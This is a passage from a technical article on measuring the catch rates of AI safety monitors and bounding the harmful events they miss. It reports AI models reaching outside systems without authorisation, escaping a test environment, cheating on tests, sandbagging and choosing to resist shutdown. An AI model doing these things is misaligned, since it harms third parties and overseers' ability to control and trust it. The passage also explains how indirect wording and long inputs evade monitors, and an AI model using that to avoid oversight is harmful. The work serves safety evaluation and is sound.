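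That probability is unknown, and raw monitor scores are often a bad substitute. In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) therefore label in batches. After each batch, they fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities and use it to choose the next batch. They tested the method on image classifiers for rare categories, which make up at most 0.1% of a collection. It estimated the F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, using up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods.

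Part of this gain came from sampling only from the highest-scoring images, in a pool that grew with each batch. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can undercount misses, but accept the bias because the method reduces variance by much more. A safety audit can't do the same, because it would never select sessions outside the pool, and its result would be the same whether those sessions contained no harmful events or thousands.

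The two designs also combine. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide the traffic into strata and then sample by score within each. In the notation above,

***R*₀ = Σ (1/*n*ₛ) × Σ *z*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ, with the inner sum over the sessions drawn from stratum *s***

where *q*ᵢ now sums to 1 within each stratum. They compared the methods on six datasets by relative efficiency, the factor by which a method reduces the mean squared error of random sampling. A relative efficiency of 9 makes each label worth about nine random ones.

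| Dataset and number of labels | Error rate to estimate | Stratified | Importance | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 100 | 0.99% | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 1,400 | 0.99% | 0.99 | 7.82 | 9.27 |
| Breast cancer, 50 | 2.46% | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Proprietary data, 500 | 0.44% | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data, 2,500 | 0.44% | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

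Stratification alone did not help on the handwritten digits. The strata were the classifier's predicted digits, and stratifying helps only if the error rate differs a good deal between strata. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly. Combining stratification with importance sampling was the safest choice overall, though importance sampling alone scored slightly higher on the proprietary data at 2,500 labels.

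These error rates are thousands of times higher than the share of missed events one would hope for in the invented assistant's unflagged traffic. If its monitor missed 20 events and a clever design made each of 25,000 labels worth nine random ones, the audit would be equivalent to 225,000 random labels. A random sample of that size would contain 0.45 missed events on average.

### What low-scoring sessions do to the bound

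Suppose the developer tries stratification anyway. The first stratum is the 50,000 unflagged sessions with scores nearest the threshold, and the second is the other 9,940,000. Auditors read 5,000 sessions from the first and find 2 harmful, then read 20,000 from the second and find none. Scaled up, these results give an estimate of 20 missed events in the first stratum and zero in the second. With 40 events caught, the estimated catch rate is 40/60, or 67%.

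To get a 95% bound on the total, the developer can compute a 97.5% ceiling for each of the two strata and add them, since the chance that either ceiling is too low is then at most 5%. The ceiling near the threshold is 72 missed events. Reviewers found no harmful sessions in the low-scoring stratum, but its ceiling is 1,833 because each session they read represents 497 sessions. The total is about 1,900, so the catch rate could be as low as 2%.

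| Audit of unflagged sessions | Sessions read | Harmful events found | 95% ceiling on missed events | Floor on the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,000 | 0 | 9,970 | 0.4% |
| Stratified by score | 25,000 | 2 | 1,900 | 2% |
| Random | 25,000 | 0 | 1,200 | 3% |
| Random, 5% of sessions | 499,500 | 0 | 60 | 40% |
| Random, 24% of sessions | 2.4 million | 0 | 10 | 80% |

A random audit of 25,000 sessions would probably have found no missed events and given a slightly stronger guarantee than the stratified audit of the same size. In the worst case, all the missed events are in the sessions least likely to be read. After a clean result, the ceiling on the number of missed events is therefore about 3 divided by the smallest chance that any session had of being read. The stratified audit gave low-scoring sessions a 0.20% chance, while a random audit of the same size gives every session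 0.25%. Sampling by score finds more misses and produces a better estimate, but it can't improve the guarantee unless the developer also assumes something about the sessions that are rarely read.

A developer might argue that a low-scoring session is at most a thousandth as likely to be harmful as one near the threshold. The 2 events found near the threshold would then bound the rate of harmful sessions in both strata, and the floor would rise from 2% to about 35%. But this argument relies on the monitor's low scores, which may be wrong and which the audit is meant to check. If the monitor relies on blunt wording to detect harm, an indirectly worded harmful request can score as low as a request for a recipe.

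The estimate of 67% is fragile for the same reason. Finding one harmful session among the 20,000 low-scoring ones would have added 497 estimated misses and cut the estimated catch rate to 7%.

### Cheap labels corrected by trusted ones

A strong model can read millions of sessions that people can't, but its labels contain mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of trusted human labels to measure those mistakes and subtract them. Let *f* be the model's label for a session and *y* the human one, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimated share of harmful sessions is

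**average of *f* over all sessions the model labelled + average of (*y* − *f*) over a random sample that people also labelled**

The first average is precise but may be biased. The second estimates that bias, so the sum is right on average even if the model is inaccurate. An inaccurate model only makes the second average noisier.

For example, a model might check 100,000 sessions for a common fault, such as an agent overselling its results, and mark 5% as faulty. People then read a random 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions and disagree with the model on 11: they clear 8 that it had marked and find faults in 3 that it had passed. The correction is (3 − 8)/1,000, or −0.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 4.5%, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.7 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would have given plus or minus 1.3 points, and people would have had to read almost four times as many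 sessions to match the precision of the combined method.

The method gains so much here because disagreements are much rarer than faults, yet common enough to count. When harm is very rare, there are too few disagreements to count. Suppose a strong model reads all 9,990,000 unflagged sessions and marks 300 as harmful, and people confirm 15 of them. Those 15 are proven misses, so the monitor's catch rate can be no higher than 40/55, or 73%. To bound what the strong model also missed, people must read a random sample of the sessions it passed. If they read 3,000 and find nothing, the ceiling on further misses is about 9,970 again. The correction also estimates a rare event, so the rule of three applies to it as it did to the original audit.

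### When auditors are wrong

The calculations so far for the invented assistant assume that auditors make no mistakes. Suppose they wrongly label 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions as harmful, which would be a good record for people reading long transcripts. They would then report about 20 of the 20,000 low-scoring sessions as harmful, all or nearly all of them mistakenly. Scaled up, these mistakes would add nearly 10,000 nonexistent misses to the estimate.

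Such auditors would also wrongly label as harmful about 5 of 5,000 harmless sessions near the threshold, so both of the harmful sessions that the audit found there could be errors. Reviewers with the same error rate would wrongly confirm about 10 of the 10,000 flagged sessions, which is a quarter of the 40 events that the monitor supposedly caught. Webber likewise warns that even a low rate of such errors can drastically inflate the estimated number of relevant documents when few exist.

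Epidemiologists, who survey for rare diseases with imperfect tests, use the Rogan–Gladen correction. Let *s* be the share of harmful sessions that the auditor recognises and *a* the share of harmless ones that the auditor condemns. If the true rate is *p*, the auditor reports harm in a share *ps* + (1 − *p*)*a* of sessions. Solving for *p* gives

***p* = (reported rate − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)**

The correction works well when the reported rate is much larger than *a*. If auditors report harm in 5% of sessions, with *a* = 0.1% and *s* = 90%, the corrected rate is 5.5%, and small errors in *a* barely change it.

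When harm is rare, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose 20 missed events remain in the assistant's unflagged traffic and the same auditors read a million sessions. They will wrongly report about 1,000 harmless sessions and correctly report 2 harmful ones. Chance moves the number of wrong reports up or down by about 32. After correction and scaling up, this moves the estimate of missed events by about 350. Since the true number is only 20, the corrected estimate is below zero nearly half the time.

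This also assumes that the developer knows *a* exactly. If it tested its auditors on 10,000 sessions known to be harmless and they judged 10 of them harmful, the 95% interval for *a* would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Using the lower end gives an estimate of about 5,800 missed events in the unflagged traffic, while using the upper end gives a negative estimate.

A better remedy is to have a second auditor reread every session the first one reported. A thousand reports are few enough to check carefully, and if the second auditor errs independently at the same rate, only one false report would remain. But their errors may not be independent, since a transcript that misled the first auditor may also mislead the second.

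Rereading the reports doesn't recover harmful sessions that the first auditor passed as harmless. Accounting for these requires a lower bound on *s*, the share of harmful sessions that auditors recognise when they read them. The upper bound on missed events must then be divided by that lower bound. If auditors recognise only half of the harmful sessions they read, the upper bound from the 3,000 clean sessions rises to about 19,900 missed events, and the lower bound on the catch rate falls from 0.4% to 0.2%.

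### Harm that comes to light months later

A label can also fit the available evidence and still change later. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting to look, but until then its records contained no sign of them.

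These incidents show that a count can be too low when some cases are found late. Before the review, an analyst who treated the 141,006 runs as clean would have put the 95% upper bound at about 2 affected runs in 100,000. Anthropic then found six, or about 4 in 100,000. The incidents don't measure how well the monitors on Anthropic's public models work, because these tests ran without them.

The July count was also incomplete. Anthropic disclosed in September that its first search, which it had delegated to AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They included a fourth incident, from January. No confidence bound calculated from the original 141,006 runs could have accounted for it, because a bound covers only the runs on the list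 the sample came from.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, found no further cases. Without a lower bound on the share of cases the search catches, that result gives no upper bound on the number it missed. The count may also change again because METR's investigation extends to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

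Like Anthropic, OpenAI has learned of an incident late. It found out only in August 2026 that an agent had accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June, so a safety figure for June compiled in early July would have left the incident out.

Epidemiologists face the same delay when they count infections during an outbreak, and they correct for it using data on past reporting delays. If a share *F* of past harmful events came to light within a month of happening, a developer can estimate the total by dividing the number known after one month by *F*. For example, if *F* is 50% and 40 events are known, the developer would estimate about 80 in total.

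*F* is hard to estimate because the developer can observe delays only for events it has already discovered, so the slowest are missing from its history. In August, for example, the history can't include a June event that takes six months to surface. The developer therefore underestimates the average delay, overestimates *F*, and makes too small a correction. Events that are never discovered are also missing from the history.

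### Counting misses with two monitors

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, could estimate the number of misses without a large random audit. Ecologists catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about half of the fish in the lake.

Two monitors can replace the two catches. Suppose the developer runs a second monitor over the same month, people review everything it flags, and they confirm 30 harmful events. The first monitor had caught 24 of these. If the two monitors err independently, the first catches about 24/30, or 80%, of all harmful events. With *A* and *B* for the numbers that each monitor caught and *m* for the number that both caught, the estimated total is

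***A* × *B* / *m* = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50**

Together the monitors caught 46 different events, so about 4 escaped both. The developer only had to review one more set of flags to estimate a catch rate of 80%. Proving that figure by random audit would have required reviewing at least 2.4 million sessions.

The saving comes entirely from assuming that the monitors miss events independently, which is false if they share blind spots. Suppose the 50 events are all bluntly worded, and the month also contained 50 indirect ones that neither monitor can recognise. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate would still be 50, but the true catch rate would be 40%. With 500 indirect events, it would be 7%. The calculation would give 80% in both cases.

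Less extreme overlap has a milder effect in the same direction. If *a* and *b* are the chances that the two monitors catch a particular event, the method estimates approximately

**true total × (average of *a* × average of *b*) / average of (*a* × *b*)**

When events that are easy for one monitor to catch are also easy for the other, the expected share caught by both is larger than the product of their average catch rates. The estimated total number of events is then too low, and the estimated catch rate is too high. Webber discusses a proposal to estimate recall from the overlap of two searches, calls the assumption of independence unrealistic, and suggests that a model could allow for the correlation. But the correlation that matters most involves events that neither monitor caught, and the overlap contains no information about those.

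The second monitor's results still put an upper limit on the first monitor's catch rate, without assuming that the two monitors are independent. The second monitor found 6 harmful events that the first had missed, so if the reviewers are right, the first monitor's catch rate is at most 40/46, or 87%.

A second source that works quite differently from the first, such as network logs or complaints from victims, would make independence more plausible. But these sources can also miss nearly everything. Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, and neither of the two it reached in July had noticed anything.

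## Measuring the catch rate on test attacks

A developer who can't find enough real harmful events can run the monitor on test attacks instead and count how many it flags. The developer already knows these are attacks and can make as many as its budget allows, so it can easily get a precise catch rate on them. But that rate may differ from the catch rate on real harmful events.

### Why developers make their own harmful sessions

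METR's *MALT* (2025) shows how scarce real examples can be. METR wanted to check monitors that look for AI agents cheating on tests or deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Its collection holds 10,919 agent transcripts, but only 103 show an agent cheating without having been told to misbehave. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, including the most severe, so it collected 1,505 more transcripts by instructing a model to misbehave.

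The best monitors caught 87% of the cheating and 78% of the sandbagging, at thresholds that flagged 5% of harmless runs. METR warns that these figures may be too high, because the instructed misbehaviour was often obvious and a model could learn to hide its intentions better. The instructed model also kept mentioning its instructions, and METR had another model edit those mentions out.

A model may also behave differently in scenarios designed to tempt it if it notices that it is being tested. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used real transcripts partly to avoid this problem.

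Training data is scarce for the same reason. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that developers almost always train probes on conversations written by a language model, because labelled real conversations are scarcest for the concepts they most want to monitor. If the same language model also writes the test attacks, a probe may score well on them only because it has learned that model's style.

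Test attacks can stand in for real events only if the monitor scores the same share of both above its threshold. The attacks can differ from real events in other ways, but they must be new to the monitor. If a developer retrains its monitor until it catches every attack in a set, the perfect score on that set is little evidence that the monitor will catch other attacks.

### Three hundred attacks on the invented assistant

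Suppose the invented assistant's developer runs 300 test attacks and the monitor misses 6. The measured miss rate is 2%, and the Clopper–Pearson bound puts a 95% ceiling of about 3.9% on the true rate. The catch rate on such attacks is then at least 96.1%. If the same holds for real events, the ceiling of 52.1 on expected catches gives a ceiling on expected misses of

**52.1 × 0.039 / 0.961 ≈ 2**

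That gives a ceiling of about 2 misses in addition to the 40 events caught, compared with 9,970 from an audit of 3,000 unflagged sessions that found no misses. Because the calculation combines two ceilings, each must hold with 97.5% confidence to give 95% overall, as in the stratified audit. This raises the result only to 2.4 misses.

The 3.9% ceiling is also valid only if the 300 attacks are independent draws. If the developer wrote 30 attacks and made ten variants of each, the monitor will probably score variants of the same attack alike. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between variants, the design effect reduces the 300 attacks to the equivalent of about 55 independent ones, and the ceiling rises to between 8% and 9%. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* tested several wordings of each request and accounted for the similarity between them by resampling whole requests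 to calculate its intervals.

These corrections are small compared with the error that can arise if the test attacks are of the wrong kinds.

### An average over kinds of harmful event

The overall catch rate *r* depends on the mix of harmful events:

***r* = Σ *w*ₖ × *r*ₖ, summing over the kinds *k***

where *w*ₖ is the share of real harmful events that are of kind *k*, and *r*ₖ is the monitor's catch rate on that kind. The weights add up to 1. A test set produces an average of the same form, but its weights reflect how many attacks of each kind the developer decided to include.

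Suppose 270 of the 300 test attacks were bluntly worded and 30 were indirect, and the monitor missed 6, all of them indirect. Its miss rate was then 2% overall but 20% on indirect attacks. The 2% rate is right for real attacks only if a tenth of them are indirect. If half are indirect, the miss rate is 10%, and if all are, it is 20%.

When the weights are unknown, the developer can rely only on the fact that an average is never lower than its lowest component:

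***r* ≥ the lowest *r*ₖ**

All the real events might be of the worst kind, so a floor that holds for every possible set of weights can be no higher than the floor for that kind. The monitor missed 6 of the 30 indirect attacks, which gives a 95% ceiling of 36% on their miss rate. The floor on the overall catch rate is therefore 64%, and the ceiling on expected misses is 29 instead of 2.

The developer can compute a 95% floor for each kind of attack and use the lowest, without making each floor stricter. The lowest floor is too high only if the floor for the kind the monitor catches least often is too high, which happens at most 5% of the time. But each kind needs enough attacks of its own. Splitting 300 attacks evenly among ten kinds leaves 30 for each, and even if the monitor catches all 300, each floor is only 90.5%.

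The worst-kind floor also requires the developer to have tested every kind. An untested kind could have a catch rate of zero. If it makes up a share *w*₀ of real events, the floor becomes

***r* ≥ (1 − *w*₀) × the lowest tested *r*ₖ**

If *w*₀ could be anything up to 1, there is no floor.

Confirmed catches give some information about the weights. Suppose reviewers sort the assistant's 40 catches and find 36 blunt events and 4 indirect ones. If the monitor catches 80% of indirect events, about 5 of them occurred. This doesn't work for a kind of event that the monitor never catches, because reviewers have no catches of that kind to count.

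### Requests that the model would answer

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* measured how much the catch rate depends on a request's wording. The researchers wrote blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 and judged that the three versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of cases.

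The researchers then gave each version to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, eight times. They counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. It answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

The indirect versions still drew harmful answers, so they were not simply milder requests. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. For 297 of these, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Human annotators judged a sample of the answers against the original requests and rated nearly all of the sample harmful.

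The study tested seven monitors on the same requests. Four were classifiers that read only the text. The other three, two probes and Latent Guard, used Gemma's internal activity. Latent Guard compares that activity with examples of harmful and harmless requests. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from real users.

| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged, when the model refuses | Indirect requests flagged, when the model answers |
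|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 94% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 99% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 66% | 24% |

Most of this weakness would not show up in an ordinary benchmark, because few of the requests are indirect. In their original wording, 335 of the 647 requests were blunt, 298 were direct and only 14 were indirect. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of blunt requests, 77% of direct ones and 15% of indirect ones, so weighting those rates by the benchmarks' mix gives a catch rate of about 84%. It caught 4% of the indirect requests that the model would answer.

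Requests that the model answers matter most for a bound on harm, since a request that it refuses does little damage even if the monitor misses it. A developer that mixes refused and answered requests in one test set can report a high catch rate that comes mainly from the refused ones.

Loosening the thresholds helped only partly. When the researchers let the four text classifiers flag 10% of harmless requests, the classifiers still missed more than a third of the 344 requests on average. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced Gemma with Qwen3-32B. The best text classifier missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

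Combining monitors helped little. The best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests. The best pair in which either monitor could raise the alarm missed 108, but it flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. At that false alarm rate, the best single monitor missed 116. When the researchers held every combination to 1% false alarms, the best such pair missed 163 and all seven monitors together missed 184.

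Part of the problem is that each added monitor brings its own false alarms, so all the thresholds have to rise. The monitors also tended to miss the same requests. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed requests together more often than they would have if their misses were independent. The best pair had 163 joint misses, compared with the 149 expected under independence.

To find out why, the researchers looked inside the models. Gemma's internal signal of harmfulness weakened as the wording softened, which also weakens any probe that relies on it. Qwen3Guard's signal weakened in the same way.

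The researchers then calculated the average change in Qwen3Guard's internal activity between the indirect and blunt versions of a request. They added this change to its activity as it processed indirect requests that the model would answer, leaving the text unaltered. Its flag rate rose from 26% to 100%. A change calculated only from harmless requests raised the rate to 96%, which suggests that the classifier treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. The researchers consider the result consistent with this explanation but not proof of it, because they tested only one classifier.

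The researchers trained Qwen3Guard on 450 requests, each in all three wordings. This raised its catch rate on indirect requests that the model would answer from 24% to 98% in a separate test set. But the monitor also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data cut this false alarm rate to 1.1% and lowered the catch rate to 89%.

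The study gives catch rates for the mixture formula but no weights, because it did not measure how often real misusers word their requests indirectly. It tested only single requests in English, so it gives no catch rates for longer conversations.

### Long inputs and Gemini's probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that failed on a different kind of attack. They built probes for Google DeepMind to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their training data included 1,928 short attacks and 41 multi-turn attacks, which are conversations that start innocently and become malicious.

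They chose each probe's threshold on a separate validation set of short attacks and ordinary harmless requests. Because attacks are rare in real traffic, they gave the false alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. The final test used five kinds of attack, three of which appeared in neither the training nor the validation data: attacks inside very long inputs, existing jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) and disguised attacks written by another model. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

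The table gives the miss rates for a plain attention probe, the improved probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor.

| Test attacks | Kind used in training | Kind used in validation | Plain attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | Yes | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Multi-turn | Yes | No | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| In long inputs | No | No | 88% | 3% | 6% |
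| Existing jailbreaks | No | No | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| Written by another model | No | No | 43% | 42% | 21% |

A developer who tested the plain probe only on short attacks would have reported a miss rate of 10%. If a third of real attacks came in long inputs and the rest were short, the true miss rate would be 36%.

The plain probe gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score *v* and a weight α, then takes the weighted average of the scores over the whole input. It failed on long inputs because a harmful passage of a few lines barely changes an average over as many as a million tokens.

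The selected probe averages over short windows instead and keeps the highest result:

**score = the maximum over all positions *t* of Σ αⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σ αⱼ, summing over the 10 tokens that end at *t***

Harmless text elsewhere in the input can no longer dilute a suspicious window. But a longer input has more windows that can trigger a false alarm, and the false alarm rate on long harmless inputs rose from 0% to 1.2%. Another design, which added up the scores of the highest-scoring tokens, caught every attack in long inputs but flagged 82% of long harmless inputs.

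Training the plain probe on long inputs also cut its miss rate on them to 1.3%. But it made training 22 times as expensive, because the internal activity for those inputs didn't fit in the memory of the researchers' chips.

Neither repair fixed the other weaknesses. The selected probe still missed 42% of the attacks written by another model, so the worst-kind floor on its catch rate is only 58%, even before allowing for sampling error. Kramár and colleagues also chose this probe after comparing results on these test sets, so its figures may be slightly too favourable. A developer that wanted a confidence bound would have to run the probe on new attacks.

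### When a harder test gives a safe estimate

The best argument for test attacks is that they can be harder to catch than real ones. Skilled testers who know how a monitor works should be able to evade it more often than a typical misuser can. If the monitor still catches 96% of their attacks, it should catch at least 96% of real harmful events. The test attacks then don't have to match real events exactly. It is enough that, for every kind of event,

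**catch rate on test attacks ≤ catch rate on real events**

If this inequality holds, the worst-kind floor from the tests also applies to real events. The estimate may be very cautious. For example, if testers evade the invented assistant's monitor half the time, the ceiling on its expected misses is 52, even if ordinary misusers almost never evade it.

A monitor can have a low miss rate because the test attacks were weak. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from below 1% to 23%, depending on which test attacks the evaluators used. For the invented assistant, a miss rate of 23% would raise the ceiling on expected misses from 2 to about 16.

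The attacks must also be hard for the particular monitor. Gemini's plain attention probe missed only 2% of jailbreaks, which are designed to defeat safeguards, but 10% of ordinary short attacks. It did far worse on long inputs, even though the harmful requests in them weren't necessarily disguised. A developer who assumed jailbreaks were the hardest case would have overestimated this probe's catch rate.

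In related fields, artificial test cases are sometimes easier than real ones and sometimes harder. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on reviewing code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 that a program had inserted. Mahmud suggests the inserted bugs were easier to find because each changes a single visible symbol, while the real bugs are in code that a language model wrote to look right. A test with only inserted bugs would have understated the miss rate on real bugs by a factor of three.

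*DataTrace* (2026) found the opposite for two of the three models it tested on tracing faults in data systems. The strongest model found the cause of 43% of the inserted faults and 70% of the real ones. The comparison used only 10 real incidents, and the inserted faults differed in type from the real ones.

To show that its test attacks are hard enough, a developer needs to compare them with real events that came to light without the monitor, such as through complaints or an audit, and check how many of those the monitor had flagged. The invented assistant's 40 confirmed events can't be used for this, because the monitor caught all of them by definition. If the monitor had flagged all of 10 events found in other ways, the 95% floor on the real catch rate would be 74%. Raising that floor to the 96.1% from the test attacks would take 76 such events without a miss, and even these might be easier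 to catch than the events that nobody discovered.

To test the new monitor for its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But the company did not publish a catch rate, and it cautions that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay.

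## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Test attacks estimate the catch rate, but the number of missed events also depends on the base rate. Before release there is no traffic to audit, so the developer must predict how often the model will do harm from tests that may show no harm. If the invented assistant's model answers 1,000 test queries harmlessly, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on its rate of harmful answers. With one query per session, that means up to 30,000 harmful events in 10 million monthly sessions. Researchers have tried to get tighter estimates by measuring how close the model comes to a harmful answer on each test query.

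### Each query has its own risk

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A single answer per query can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from zero.

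Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five open models 313 harmful questions from a public benchmark, without disguising the questions. They compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, single most likely answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
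|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge labeled answers as harmful or harmless, and its mistakes may account for some of the increase. A judge that wrongly labeled 1 harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would flag about 63% of questions at least once. Olmo's rate was 17.9%, so this judge probably makes this mistake less often than 1 time in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers.

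Each query in deployment adds its elicitation probability to the expected number of harmful answers. A million queries with a probability of 1 in a billion add a total of 0.001, while ten queries with a probability of 1 in 10 add a total of 1. In a large deployment, a few of the worst queries can therefore cause nearly all the harm, and a small test set probably contains none of them.

### Extending the tail

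Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, forecast how risky the worst queries in a large deployment will be from a much smaller test set. They estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test query and convert it to a score:

**ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)**

The score rises with *p* and spreads out probabilities that are all close to zero. The next step is to measure how quickly queries thin out towards the top scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in large samples follow one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the tail is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

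**ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *u* − *v*ψ**

where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. They fit *u* and *v* to the ten highest test scores by least squares. Among *n* deployment queries, the worst should have roughly the score that 1 query in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* and solving gives

**ψ(*n*) = (ln *n* + *u*) / *v***

and reversing the first formula turns this score back into a probability. On this line, the logarithm of *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

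Suppose the invented assistant's developer tests for one severe kind of harm, which none of the 40 confirmed events involved. The fitted line gives the riskiest query in 100 a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing that harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

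| Number of queries | Forecast probability of harm for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 16% |

Adding up the probabilities along the whole line gives about 13 expected harmful answers in 10 million sessions. About 12 of them come from the riskiest thousandth of queries, and a test set of 1,000 queries contains only about one of those. If the monitor catches at least 64% of harmful answers, the lower bound for the kind of test attack it caught least often, it would miss at most about 5 a month.

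The forecast of 13 is far below the 30,000 that the rule of three allows, but it is an estimate with no confidence level. It also depends heavily on the riskiest queries in the test set. If the line had put the risk of the riskiest query in 1,000 at 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast would have more than tripled.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability that the tested model would produce one specific sentence containing the key information. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000.

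They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown. Here the 100,000 "queries" were different system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play.

The table compares the Gumbel method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

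| What they forecast | Gumbel tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: probability for the riskiest prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel method did better throughout, but its average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50. Its forecasts for the riskiest misuse query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a geometric average of at least about 3,000 times. The error for the riskiest system prompt was probably tiny because the probabilities were already close to 1, which left less room for error.

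When a forecast is used as a safety ceiling, underestimates are the most harmful errors. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk of the riskiest misuse query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A developer using the Gumbel forecast as a ceiling would therefore need to add a margin.

For the riskiest query, the longest extrapolation in these tests was from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. For the chance of at least one harmful answer, the longest was from 100 to 500,000, a factor of 5,000, but the researchers simulated these larger deployments by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries. The invented assistant's forecast goes further, from 1,000 to 10 million, a factor of 10,000. Jones and colleagues argue that larger deployments need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but they did not test this, because checking such a forecast would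 require generating millions or billions of queries.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

The probability of one specific sentence doesn't count other ways of giving the same harmful information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts remained accurate, but this approach takes a lot of compute. A harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes 10,000 samples on average to appear once, and the developer needs estimates for many queries.

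Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which auditors can also use to choose sessions. They make an unsafe copy of the model by weakening the internal signal associated with refusal, and sample *k* answers from the copy. As in an audit, they then weight each answer to correct for how much likelier the copy was to write it:

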